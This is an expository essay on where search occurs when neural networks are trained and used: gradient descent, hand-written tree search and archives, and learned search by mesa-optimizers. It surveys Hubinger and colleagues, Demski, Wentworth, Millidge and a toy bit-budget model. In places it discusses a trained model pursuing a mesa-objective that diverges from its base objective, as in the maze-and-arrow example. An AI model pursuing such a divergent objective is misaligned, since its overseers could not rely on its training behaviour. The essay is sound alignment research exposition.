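# Search by the training process and search by the trained model

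## Where can search happen when a neural network is trained and used?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. This algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would improve the network's score on the training task, adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. After training, the network is deployed, meaning that people use it, usually with its weights frozen.

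Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains networks to act. The network serves as a policy, which chooses an action based on what an agent, such as a game player or a robot, observes. The environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Some tasks give rewards often (a video game may add points every few seconds), but others have a sparse reward, which comes so rarely that an agent acting at random almost never gets it.

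An agent in a maze can move in one of four directions at each step, and it gets a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. If only one sequence of 40 moves leads out and the episode stops after 40 moves, an agent moving at random will reach the exit about once in 10^24 episodes. Until it does, every episode scores zero, so gradient descent has no difference in score to work from. Unless a human shows the way, something has to search the possible routes for one that works. The training algorithm could do this, or a program that engineers run alongside the network, or a procedure that the network learned during training.

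### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Search means generating several options, evaluating them, and keeping those that score well, as when looking through routes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches over weights, and so is a planning algorithm, which searches over plans.

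A bottle cap is the result of optimization but is not itself an optimizer. Its designer searched through many possible tools to find one that would reliably keep water in the bottle, but nothing inside the cap compares options. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same about image classifiers, which training optimizes for low error but which generally do no optimizing of their own.

Training might also produce weights that carry out a planning algorithm, which predicts the results of various plans and picks the plan with the best prediction. There would then be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The base objective is whatever the training process selects for, which in reinforcement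 learning is generally the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search selects for. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is one that training arrived at and that produced good scores on the training tasks.

The two objectives can therefore differ. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger illustrated this by imagining a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then deployed in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that looks for routes to the exit and a model that looks for routes to the arrow would behave identically during training and differ only afterwards. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states more generally that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. It adds that reinforcement learning is not required, because gradient descent on next-word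 prediction could also produce a mesa-optimizer.

Whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good behaviour alone does not show that it is one. Suppose two agents both find their way out of a maze that neither has seen before. One is an optimizer because it works out several routes internally, compares them and takes the best. The other is not an optimizer because it only follows the left-hand wall, a rule that eventually leads out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary.

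Hubinger made the same argument in the AXRP interview, saying that nobody can tell from behaviour in training alone whether a model has an internal search and an objective or is a bundle of heuristics that gives the same results. Hubinger's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It looked as though it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it ran mostly on heuristics, with little search. A definition in terms of structure lets researchers ask whether gradient descent tends to favour that structure, for instance because a search procedure is simple. However, applying such a definition requires looking inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that this was hard, because researchers could read so little from a network's internals and had no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

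### Four places for search

Hubinger and colleagues describe two levels at which optimization can happen. The base optimizer can select a highly tuned network, or the network can select highly tuned actions each time it runs. This distinction works well enough for a network on its own but is harder to apply to chess programs. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi at the time combined a network with a hand-written tree search, which branches over possible next moves and their consequences. The paper counts that search as optimization at the level of the learned algorithm, even though programmers wrote it and training did not produce it. The paper later suggests that hard-coded search might reduce the benefit of mesa-optimizers because it leaves less optimizing for the network to do, which only makes sense if hard-coded search is different from learned search.

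A similar problem arises in training, where hand-written search can run alongside gradient descent without being part of it. To distinguish these cases, we need to separate four places where search can happen, and the maze agent can serve as an example of each.

Gradient descent searches over settings of the weights. It tests only whether slightly different weights would have scored better, not individual routes through the maze. If the maze is the same in every episode and the agent sometimes reaches the exit, gradient descent may find weights that amount to a memorized list of turns. This search ends when training ends, and the weights it found remain.

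Engineers can add external search during training, which is hand-written code that looks for good routes for the network to learn from. One version, used by the exploration algorithm Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the cells that earlier episodes reached and the moves that led there. The code repeatedly returns to an archived cell, explores from it and stores what it finds, until a stored route ends at the exit and can serve as training data. Another version is a tree search, which starts from the agent's current cell, works out where each move would lead, then where each following move would lead, and turns the result into a recommendation for the network to imitate.

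It is tempting to lump all this together with gradient descent, since an archive and a tree search also lie outside the trained network and also belong to training. But they go through routes, while gradient descent goes through weights, and neither of them changes a single weight. AlphaZero shows the division clearly. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it from nothing but the rules and games against itself. For any position, its network puts out a set of move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, an estimate of how the game will end. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to simulate many continuations, and returns a new set of move probabilities, **π**. AlphaZero draws its moves from **π** until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient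 descent then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The tree search enters the formula through **π**, and less directly through *z*, since it chose the moves that led to that result. Gradient descent treats both as fixed. The search and the gradient descent also ran on separate hardware, with 5,000 processors generating games and 64 others training the networks.

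External search during training both finds data and supplies learning targets. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested these two uses separately in MuZero, a related system that learns its own model of the environment and runs its tree search inside that model. Each use helped without the other. Variants were scored on a scale from 0% for a randomly initialized policy to 100% for the full system, taking the median across environments. A variant that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and did not search when acting, scored 46.7%. Adding deep search only to compute the targets raised the score to 68.5%, and adding it only to choose the actions that generate training data raised it to 66.7%.

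Engineers can also leave the search code running at deployment. At a junction, the maze agent's code then explores the next few moves, uses the network to score the cells they lead to, and picks the move with the best prospects, instead of simply acting on the network's first guess. AlphaZero played its matches this way, with one minute per move. It searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat. Silver and colleagues credit the network with focusing the search on the most promising lines. The deployed system is a network plus a search program, and its playing strength depends on both.

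Finally, the network itself may search. Given a new maze, it would compute candidate routes in its internal activations, evaluate them, and output the first move of the best one. This is learned search, the only one of the four cases in which the trained network is clearly a mesa-optimizer. Some evidence that it happens comes from Sokoban, a puzzle fairly similar to the maze, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Sokoban agent, trained without a built-in planner, that appears to form plans internally and modify them according to whether they are feasible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the mechanism in a Sokoban network and finds that many of its internal channels directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or further ahead.

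Engineers can deliberately train a model to search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) gave one kind of language model both external and learned search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. In the external version, a Monte Carlo tree search controller calls the model to predict the next board and to score moves. For the internal version, they wrote out search trees as text and trained the model on them, so that a single call produces a whole tree and a final move. People chose how to build the training trees, and engines such as Stockfish scored the positions. The internal version still counts as learned search because, after training, the model's weights carry out the procedure without a controller.

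TreeQN is harder to place. Hubinger and colleagues mention it as a network that is an optimizer by design, because its designers built a tree search into its architecture. Training only tunes the numbers that the search uses, so when we ask what training can produce, TreeQN's search belongs with external search even though it runs inside the network.

| Place | What is searched over | When | By what | What remains when training ends |
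|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Settings of the weights | Training | The base optimizer | The final weights |
| External search in training | Routes through the maze | Training | Hand-written archive or tree search | Only what the network learned from the routes and targets |
| External search at deployment | Next moves and where they lead | Each decision in use | Hand-written tree search, guided by the network | The search code and the network, running together |
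| Learned search | Routes through the maze at hand | Whenever the network runs | The network's own computations | The search procedure, stored in the weights |

One system can combine several of these. AlphaZero is trained by gradient descent and uses external search in both training and play, and its network might in principle have learned some search of its own. The table sorts searches only by where they happen. The researcher Abram Demski draws a different distinction, between selection, which tries many options and outputs one, and control, which steers along a single path.

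### Background planning and decision-time planning

Reinforcement learning has older terms for part of this: decision-time planning and background planning. Planning means choosing actions by working out where possible sequences of actions would lead. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes both styles. Decision-time planning chooses a single action for the agent's current situation. It typically runs a model of the environment forward from that situation, estimates how good the outcomes are, and discards those estimates once the agent has chosen. Background planning uses simulated experience to keep improving stored value estimates for many situations, often long before the agent meets them, so the agent needs only a quick query of those estimates to act.

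In the maze, an agent using background planning would simulate many walks and gradually correct the stored values of cells all over the grid. With decision-time planning, it would wait until it stood at a junction and look ahead from there.

Background planning, which improves a policy, corresponds roughly to external search in training, and decision-time planning, which chooses an action, corresponds roughly to external search at deployment. The match is rough because the older terms are defined by what the planning is for. AlphaZero's tree search picks actual moves during its training games, which is decision-time planning, but the output of the same search is then used as a target for improving the policy, so Hamrick and colleagues treat such methods as hybrids. The terms also don't distinguish planners by where they came from. A network that works out routes in its own activations and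 a hand-written tree search that calls a network without that ability are both doing decision-time planning.

For mesa-optimizers, the central issue is where the planner came from. According to one argument, sparse rewards force a model to plan, because an agent without foresight would almost never reach them. Yet some prominent successes on sparse-reward tasks relied on external search. These successes may weaken the argument, or the external search may only postpone learned planning until the model must act without it.

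## Do the existing distinctions tell the two kinds of search apart?

Much of the writing on mesa-optimizers classifies optimization by features such as whether failed attempts count against the system, or whether the system tries its options in the world or in a model of the world. These distinctions matter because arguments about learned search often rely on them, but most don't separate hand-written search from search learned in training.

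### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) responds to the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had just published. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski argued that "space of possibilities" can mean two quite different things.

Simulated annealing is the standard example of selection. The algorithm starts with a candidate solution, such as one setting of a network's weights, scores it, tries a modified version, and repeats. Early on it often accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck, but later it rarely does. Eventually it outputs a single candidate. It can try any candidate in the space, trying one does not affect how good the others are, and a bad candidate wastes only the time spent scoring it.

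A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of control. It has sensors and a means of steering, and it flies only one path. It gets partial feedback along the way, and every turn affects both where it ends up and which turns are still possible. It hits a small target only in the sense that most of the paths it might have flown would have missed. This makes its optimization harder to measure than that of simulated annealing, where we can compare the output with a random candidate. For the missile, we would first have to decide which other flights were possible, what an unguided flight would look like and, if nothing in its circuits represents a goal, what the goal is.

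A chess program does both selection and control. In a real game, it is a controller because it cannot take a move back and every move matters. It chooses each move by selection, examining many possible moves and evaluating them separately.

The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection. It excludes bottle caps, as they intended, but Demski points out that it also excludes thermostats and plants, even though plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments. A guided missile could have a simple model of the world containing an explicit objective and still fall outside the definition, because it calculates its steering from a formula instead of comparing options.

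### Three attempts at a criterion

Demski had no formal definition of the two clusters and looked for one feature that would separate them. One candidate was perfect feedback. An idealized selection process can measure exactly how good any option is, and its only difficulty is the number of options, whereas a controller gets the full result too late to change anything. The idea has some appeal because selection does turn into control as evaluation becomes harder. A program can check every option when scoring is very easy, but has to output one without testing any when scoring is infeasible.

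But many selection processes have poor feedback. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, estimates the score from a small random sample of data. A chess program doesn't have enough computing power to calculate the true value of a move, so it estimates the value by looking some moves ahead. Controllers can also have good feedback, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

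Another candidate distinction was whether one choice affects later ones. Walking down one corridor of a maze changes which corridors the agent can enter next, while scoring one set of weights leaves the others as good as they were. The multi-armed bandit problem is a counterexample. A gambler faces several slot machines with fixed but unknown odds, so no pull affects the value of any later pull. Demski still considers this a control problem because the gambler really wins or loses money each time, and must therefore weigh trying uncertain machines against playing the one that has paid best so far.

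This suggested a criterion based on whether intermediate results matter. With an offline algorithm, only the end result matters, so gradient descent can run for millions of steps before it does anything useful. Every result of an online algorithm matters, so few engineers would let an untrained network learn from scratch while serving customers on a live website. Demski thought this was the best of the three criteria but found a counterexample to it too. Evolution by natural selection is clearly selection, yet it looks more like an online algorithm.

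The offline criterion describes fairly well how engineers build agents. Training is mostly selection, because failed episodes do no harm as long as the final weights work. Each action counts once the agent is deployed, so it is then mostly doing control. Demski noted that researchers originally conceived reinforcement learning as an online method but very often use it offline to produce effective agents.

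Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, places gradient descent somewhere between selection and control, because it moves through the space of weights and picks each new point based on the last one. Manheim still counts almost all actual uses of it as selection.

*Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) separates selective processes, which shape behaviour by keeping whatever worked, from predictive ones, in which predictions about the outcome guide behaviour. Gradient descent on Atari games is selective, tree search in Connect Four is predictive, and AlphaZero is a mixture because it trains a policy on its own simulated play. This seems closer to what we need than Demski's distinction, which counts both gradient descent and tree search as selection. However, a footnote also counts behaviour as predictive if a predicting entity crafted it, so a network that merely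 copies the moves of a tree search might qualify without predicting anything itself.

One reader of *Optimisation* doubted that gradient descent is selection, because it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it selects among the possible small steps from the current weights. Either way, gradient descent works on weights, not on routes through a maze, so whether it counts as selection makes little difference to where search happens.

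### Searches inside controllers, and controllers made by search

Demski describes two common ways in which selection and control fit together. In one, the controller has a search inside it, as in a chess program. We can judge such a program by how well its search finds moves that score highly in its model of the game, or by how often it wins. If the model is wrong, the program can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Similarly, a robot with a poor model of the room may find a plan that is excellent according to that model and still walk into a table.

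In the other arrangement, a search produces a controller. Engineers might run gradient descent in a physics simulation to train a network that steers a robot, and natural selection produced animals by testing genes in the real world. Demski adds that an efficient search algorithm is itself a kind of controller, because each evaluation uses computing time that the algorithm cannot get back. Some algorithms build a model of which regions of the search space score well and use it to decide what to evaluate next.

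The two kinds of search are independent. Every network trained by gradient descent is a product of search, but it may or may not search when it runs. The same training process could produce both the maze agent that follows the left-hand wall and the one that compares routes before it moves, and both act as controllers. So we can know that training is mostly selection and deployment is mostly control without knowing whether the deployed controller searches.

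Manheim's account of mesa-optimizers has the same limitation. Manheim calls a mesa-optimizer a critical case of a control system that optimizes and, in later posts in the series, describes mesa-optimizers in general as control systems built within selection systems. In the running example, engineers designing a rocket cheaply simulate many designs and flight paths, build and test a few rockets, and settle on a final design. This process is largely selection. The finished rocket's guidance system then fires the engines to keep the rocket near the chosen path, which is control.

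On this account, the guidance system is a mesa-optimizer relative to the design process, although it probably cannot pick a new path. Hubinger and colleagues would call it an optimizer only if it searched over alternatives. The account correctly describes a mesa-optimizer as a controller that a selection process produced, but a wall-following policy also fits that description.

In a reply to Demski, one author of the mesa-optimizer paper agreed that selection and control are two kinds of analysis, not two kinds of object. The author connected this to the paper's distinction between the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective. The mesa-objective is the objective of the network's internal search, so finding it means analysing the network as a selector. The behavioural objective is whatever the network's behaviour appears to optimize, so finding it means analysing the network as a controller.

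The author also explained why the paper focused on selectors. Given a very different input, a selector will still choose something that scores well on its own objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had fairly low confidence in this.

*Selection vs Control as distinguishing different types of “space of possibilities”* points out that a missile with an internal map is always a controller if the possibilities we have in mind are real flights, but is a selector if they are the flights represented on its map and it searches among those. When we ask about learned search, we therefore have to specify that we mean options represented in the network's own activations.

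Even knowing a system's internal structure may reveal less about its behaviour than one would hope. A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* observed that a robot built to use one mental strategy can emulate a robot built to use another. The reviewer found the distinction more useful for broadening expectations about future systems than for narrowing them.

### Map and territory

The researcher John Wentworth proposed another way to divide the same examples, according to where the options are. Suppose we have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that is no heavier than a reference weight. We could use a balance scale to check the rocks one at a time, discarding any heavier than the reference and keeping the heaviest of the others so far. This is search in the territory, because it compares actual rocks.

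Alternatively, we could weigh every rock, put the weights in a spreadsheet, and go down the list in the same way. This is search in the map. The algorithm is the same, except that with the map we have to go back to the pile at the end and find the right rock.

Making a map takes work, but we can start before we know the task, and use the same map for many tasks. Once the weights are in the spreadsheet, we can also find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. But the map can be wrong or incomplete. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, or the task may concern something nobody recorded, such as the colour of the rocks. Searching in the territory avoids most of these problems because it needs no stored information about rocks it isn't currently comparing.

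Wentworth thinks this is usually the better way to understand the examples of selection and control, because untried options exist only in a model. The two distinctions do not match perfectly, since natural selection is selection but takes place in the territory. A thermostat also operates in the territory, without comparing options in advance.

In the maze, a search that archives routes after the agent has walked them takes place in the territory, while a tree search that uses the rules of movement to work out where each step would lead takes place in the map. This classification depends on what we count as the world. If the maze simulates a real building where a robot will later operate, all of training takes place in a map of that building.

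Knowing that a search takes place in a map does not tell us what is doing the searching. A hand-written tree search and a network that compares routes in its activations both search in a map. Finding a map inside a network is some evidence that the network could plan, but the network might use the map only to track its position. A guided missile, for example, might use a map this way and calculate its steering from a formula.

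### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes direct optimization from amortized optimization. Direct optimization works out the best response to a situation when the situation arises. Amortized optimization learns a function that maps situations to good responses, and afterwards only has to evaluate that function.

Let *x* be a task instance, such as one maze, *y* a possible answer, such as a route, and *f*(*y*; *x*) the cost of that answer, such as the length of the route. Millidge writes the formulas for a problem in statistics, but in general terms direct optimization is

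*y*⋆(*x*) = arg min over *y* of *f*(*y*; *x*)

and amortized optimization is

θ⋆ = arg min over θ of E[*L*(*y*⋆(*x*), *ŷ*(*x*; θ))]

Here "arg min" means the choice that makes the quantity after it as small as possible. Direct optimization searches for the best route through one particular maze and must be repeated for each new maze. Amortized optimization searches for the best network weights θ, using a collection of solved mazes. The network's proposed route for maze *x* is *ŷ*(*x*; θ), *L* measures how far it is from the solution *y*⋆(*x*), and E is the average over the collection. Once training has found θ⋆, running the network once on a new maze gives the route *ŷ*(*x*; θ⋆).

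Amortization can save a lot of time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. Each training step involves solving a batch of 1,024 small optimization problems, which takes 8 seconds from scratch. The amortized model produces solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos also treats many reinforcement-learning policies as amortized solutions to a control problem.

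A direct optimizer can supply the solutions in the training collection, as when AlphaZero's network learns from its tree search. Amos also describes training without solutions, by adjusting the weights to lower the average of the objective, *f*(*ŷ*(*x*; θ); *x*). This only helps if *f* differs across the answers the network currently produces, which a sparse reward rarely does early in training.

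There are also intermediate cases. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never accesses the objective, and semi-amortized if it does, usually over several rounds. A semi-amortized model might learn a good starting answer *y*₀ and then improve it for the instance at hand with a few steps of gradient descent:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ − α∇*f*(*y*ₜ₋₁; *x*)

where ∇*f* is the direction in which the cost rises fastest and α sets the size of the step. AlphaZero does something comparable when its tree search improves on the network's first guess.

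The distinction between direct and amortized optimization is mainly about when the computation takes place, which is close to the question of whether a model plans when it acts. But amortized training could itself produce a direct optimizer. One reason, given in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, is that searching for an answer can be better than memorizing one for each situation if a model has to produce good outputs for a wide variety of inputs. Millidge understands the problem of mesa-optimizers as the possibility that a direct optimizer forms inside the function that amortized training learns.

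Such a network would count as fully amortized under Amos's definition because it never accesses the programmers' objective *f*. But it would still search on every run, using a mesa-objective it had acquired in training.

### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Demski also drew the only distinction that applies specifically to the trained model. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (Demski, 2021) uses "mesa-searcher" for a mesa-optimizer in the standard sense, a model that searches internally, and "mesa-controller" for a model with any strategy that effectively steers towards an objective. Mesa-controllers include mesa-searchers, but also models that work like thermostats or have memorized a number of effective actions.

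Demski doubts that there is a natural boundary between the two. At one extreme is brute-force search over a large space of strategies. Heuristic search is a little less like pure search because it skips unpromising options. Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by repeatedly improving a guess, still goes through a series of possibilities, but it needs very few because it uses the structure of the problem. Calculus can give a solution directly. Decision trees involve only a little computation, and a lookup table involves hardly any. Demski proposes to include the whole range in the study of mesa-optimizers without drawing a line. But an argument about whether training produces planners does need a line, and a reasonable one separates models that compare several options from those that don't.

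Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in a discussion of *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that "mesa-controller" seems to cover any highly capable policy. Ngo preferred to speak of competent policies, some of which implement search or learning. In response, Demski proposed excluding completely short-sighted models, such as a question-answering system that gives good answers but does not steer the world in any direction. Demski did not settle on a definition of short-sighted.

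Ngo also wondered whether AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, counts as a mesa-searcher, or whether the search has to emerge in training. If the term is meant to refer only to learned search, AlphaGo does not count, because its programmers wrote its tree search by hand.

There is some reason to expect that training will often produce controllers that don't search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that, on a fixed computing budget, search uses computation and memory that could instead run a better policy. Even if this is right, gradient descent might still favour sophisticated forms of control, including control at several levels.

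A model can also adapt to new circumstances without searching. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on bandit problems, in which the network repeatedly chooses among slot machines with new odds in every episode. After training, such a network still does better as an episode goes on, even though its weights are frozen, because it passes information from one step to the next in its activations. It tries the different machines and then mostly plays the one that pays best. It can do this by keeping some record of what each machine has paid and following a rule for choosing the next one, without simulating possible sequences of pulls or comparing plans.

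This looks like a learning algorithm that has appeared inside another. Demski has a separate term for it, mesa-learning, which may or may not involve search. The result did not surprise Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. The best policy for an unknown bandit depends on which machines have paid out, so a well-trained policy will respond to that information. Shah saw this as no different from a network that plays Pong by responding to the ball's position. He considered the bandit result close to zero evidence that a network's weights encode a search algorithm.

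Demski largely accepted this and gave a similar example about weather. If rainy days tend to come in runs, a model that has learned this will predict more rain after seeing one rainy day. The model is only applying a pattern it learned in training, though it might look as though it had learned about rain from a single example. If the patterns keep changing, a good model has to adapt in more and more ways, and at some point it may be easier to learn a general method of adapting than to learn every pattern separately, though it is unclear where that point lies. On the narrower question of search, Shah's objection seems right, because a simple record of past payouts would explain the improvement equally well.

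### How the distinctions classify the main cases

The table applies each distinction to five cases from the maze. The reactive policy responds to what it observes without comparing routes, and the planning network has learned to compare them.

| Case | Selection or control | Map or territory | Direct or amortized | Mesa-search or mesa-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Selection, over weights | Territory, if the training maze counts as the world | The process that amortizes | Neither, as it is not a trained model |
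| Exploration archive | Selection, over routes | Territory, on the same condition | Direct, for the maze being explored | Neither |
| Tree search in training | Selection, even when it picks moves for a controller | Map | Direct; the network amortizes its results | Neither |
| Reactive policy | Control | Territory | Amortized | Mesa-control without search, if it steers effectively |
| Planning network | Control, with selection inside | Map | A direct optimizer that amortized training produced | Mesa-search |

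Selection versus control separates systems by whether they can tolerate failed attempts, map versus territory by whether their options are represented or real, and direct versus amortized optimization by when the computation for a decision takes place. Only mesa-search versus mesa-control is about whether the trained model itself searches, and only if we exclude search code that people wrote. During a match, AlphaZero is a controller that contains a selection process, searches in a map, and optimizes directly for each position. The same would be true of a network that had learned to plan by itself, so telling the two apart requires knowing where the search runs and whether training produced it.

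## Why might sparse rewards force a model to learn to plan?

Suppose a network gets a reward only for completing a long sequence of actions in which almost any mistake prevents success. Choosing each action for its immediate reward is useless, because only the last action is rewarded. To succeed regularly, the policy has to take early actions for the sake of later ones. Gradient descent strengthens whatever led to reward, so training should produce policies that look ahead. If the task also changes from one episode to the next, the network can't succeed by repeating what worked last time and has to work out a new sequence. It seems to follow that any network that succeeds at such tasks has learned to plan.

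Rohin Shah reached a similar conclusion from the weakness of gradient descent. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he expected developers to train AI on a huge variety of tasks. He thought gradient descent was too simple and inefficient to achieve sophisticated learning on those tasks without producing a mesa-optimizer. He put the chance of a mesa-optimizer at about 70% if essentially current techniques lead to AI of human-level generality. His argument depends on the variety of the tasks rather than how often rewards arrive.

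The argument that sparse rewards force a model to learn to plan combines three claims that need different evidence. The discovery claim is that something must search before the agent can find the reward. The execution claim is that the policy must carry out a long sequence of interdependent steps. The adaptation claim is that the policy must work out new sequences for new task instances. Sparsity alone supports only the discovery claim, which doesn't specify what does the searching.

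### Twenty junctions

A corridor has 20 junctions, and at each one an agent can go left or right. A wrong turn ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 after the 20th correct turn and nothing before that. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences of turns, so an agent that turns at random succeeds about once in 1.05 million tries.

A very simple program can find the correct sequence without looking ahead or predicting anything. It records the junction where each episode ended. Since there are only two options, every failure reveals the correct turn at that junction, and the program needs at most 20 failures before it succeeds. Go-Explore's archive uses the same kind of partial progress in much larger games.

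A network that could already plan would have no advantage on its first visit to the corridor, because it would have no way to know which turns are safe. The program also does well only because the episode ends at the first wrong turn. If the agent could keep walking after a wrong turn and learned only at the end whether all 20 turns were correct, keeping records would only prevent repeated attempts. Finding the reward would then take about 524,000 tries on average, whether the search ran inside or outside the network.

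Once the program has found the sequence, the network can learn it by imitation. Execution must still be precise, because errors accumulate. An agent that makes the correct turn 95% of the time at each of the 20 junctions reaches the end in only 36% of episodes. At 99% accuracy it gets there in 82%, and at 99.9% in 98%. But a stored list of 20 turns and a reliable count of junctions are enough to achieve this. If the floor were slippery, the agent would also have to correct its position as it went, which a controller can do without comparing routes.

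Now suppose the correct sequence changes in every episode. If the agent gets no information about the new sequence, it can't learn to do better than turning at random. If every junction has a sign pointing the right way, it only has to follow the signs. Learned search becomes useful between these extremes, such as when the agent sees a floor plan on which the wrong branches continue for several junctions before they end. It may then have to trace where each branch leads to find the right one. Memorizing answers might still work with 20 junctions, which allow only about a million possible sequences, but 40 junctions allow about 1.1 trillion.

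Sparsity makes little difference to this last step. Rewarding the agent for every correct turn would make discovery easy, but the agent would still have to work out a route through a new floor plan. If the only reward were at the end of one unchanging corridor, the agent would struggle to discover it but would have nothing new to work out afterwards.

A reader of the mesa-optimizer paper proposed a game that makes the same separation. In its one-player version, the player starts with a random string of characters and adds either A or B to the end. The game then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. After ten turns, the player wins if the first binary digit of the string is 1. Random play wins about half the time, so the reward is not sparse. But winning nearly every game seems to require computing where different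 sequences of letters lead and choosing one that wins. Shah, who had argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, replied that the claim was meant for realistic tasks, and admitted not knowing how to define those.

### A model of where the optimization happens

Hubinger and colleagues use a small mathematical model to argue that diverse environments favour learned search. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Picking out one sequence of 20 binary choices therefore takes 20 bits.

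In the model, *N* is the number of task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. *P* is the total number of bits that the base optimizer applies during training, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network applies *x* bits of its own each time it faces an instance, and *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of this. Training spends the remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits on tuning the network's behaviour directly. Since tuning for one instance is no help with the others, each gets only a share of 1/*N*. Learned search can concentrate on the instance at hand, so it contributes the full *x*. The best amount of learned search is

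*x*\* = arg max over *x* of [(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*], with *f*(*x*) ≤ *P*

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training will find the *x* that maximizes the optimization power applied to each instance. They also assume that the optimization power needed to produce a search procedure does not depend on *N*, reasoning that a general search algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs. They call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and they leave *f* unspecified.

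For illustration, let *f*(*x*) = 10*x*² and *P* = 1,000, so that each extra unit of learned search takes more of the budget than the one before. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 20*x*/*N* = 0, or *x* = *N*/20. This holds up to *N* = 200, where learned search uses the whole budget.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Training bits spent on learned search | Total bits per instance | Total without learned search |
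|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1,000.025 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

With a single corridor, learned search adds almost nothing, because the corridor needs only 20 bits and training can supply 1,000. With 100 different corridors, training alone can determine 10 of the 20 turns in each, and an agent that guesses the rest succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. At the best *x*, the total is 12.5 bits per corridor and the agent succeeds about once in 181 tries, provided it can see a floor plan to search.

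*N*, the diversity of the task, drives this result. The formula has no term for how often rewards arrive, so sparsity can affect the result only through *P*. Treating *P* as proportional to training steps makes sense if every step brings some information, but an agent turning at random in the corridor has only about a 9% chance of succeeding even once in 100,000 episodes. A sparse reward therefore reduces the budget for learning anything, including a search procedure.

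*N* is also hard to measure because, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. A thousand mazes may have different walls, but if an agent can solve them all by following the left-hand wall, they are closer to one instance than to a thousand. The relevant count is the number of instances that remain distinct after the network has learned the shortcuts they share.

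### External search can enable learned search or replace it

The quadratic cost function penalizes a small amount of learned search very little, which is probably unrealistic. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a search algorithm only if performance generally keeps improving along the way. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all.

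We can represent this by adding a fixed 300 bits to what any learned search requires, so that *f*(*x*) = 300 + 10*x*² whenever *x* is above zero. At *P* = 1,000 and *N* = 100, learned search no longer helps, because the network gets 9.5 bits per instance with it and 10 without it. It starts to help at about *N* = 110. With *N* = 200, the largest possible *x* is √70, or about 8.4, and the network gets 8.4 bits per instance with learned search and 5 without it. At *P* = 200, the network doesn't have enough bits for any learned search, however diverse the task is.

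Suppose that training on a sparse reward yields only 200 useful bits, and that engineers add external search to find successful routes for the network to learn from. If this raises *P* to 1,000, training provides enough bits for the network to learn a search procedure. The threshold at *N* = 200 is a *P* of about 327. External search during training could therefore allow a network to learn to search.

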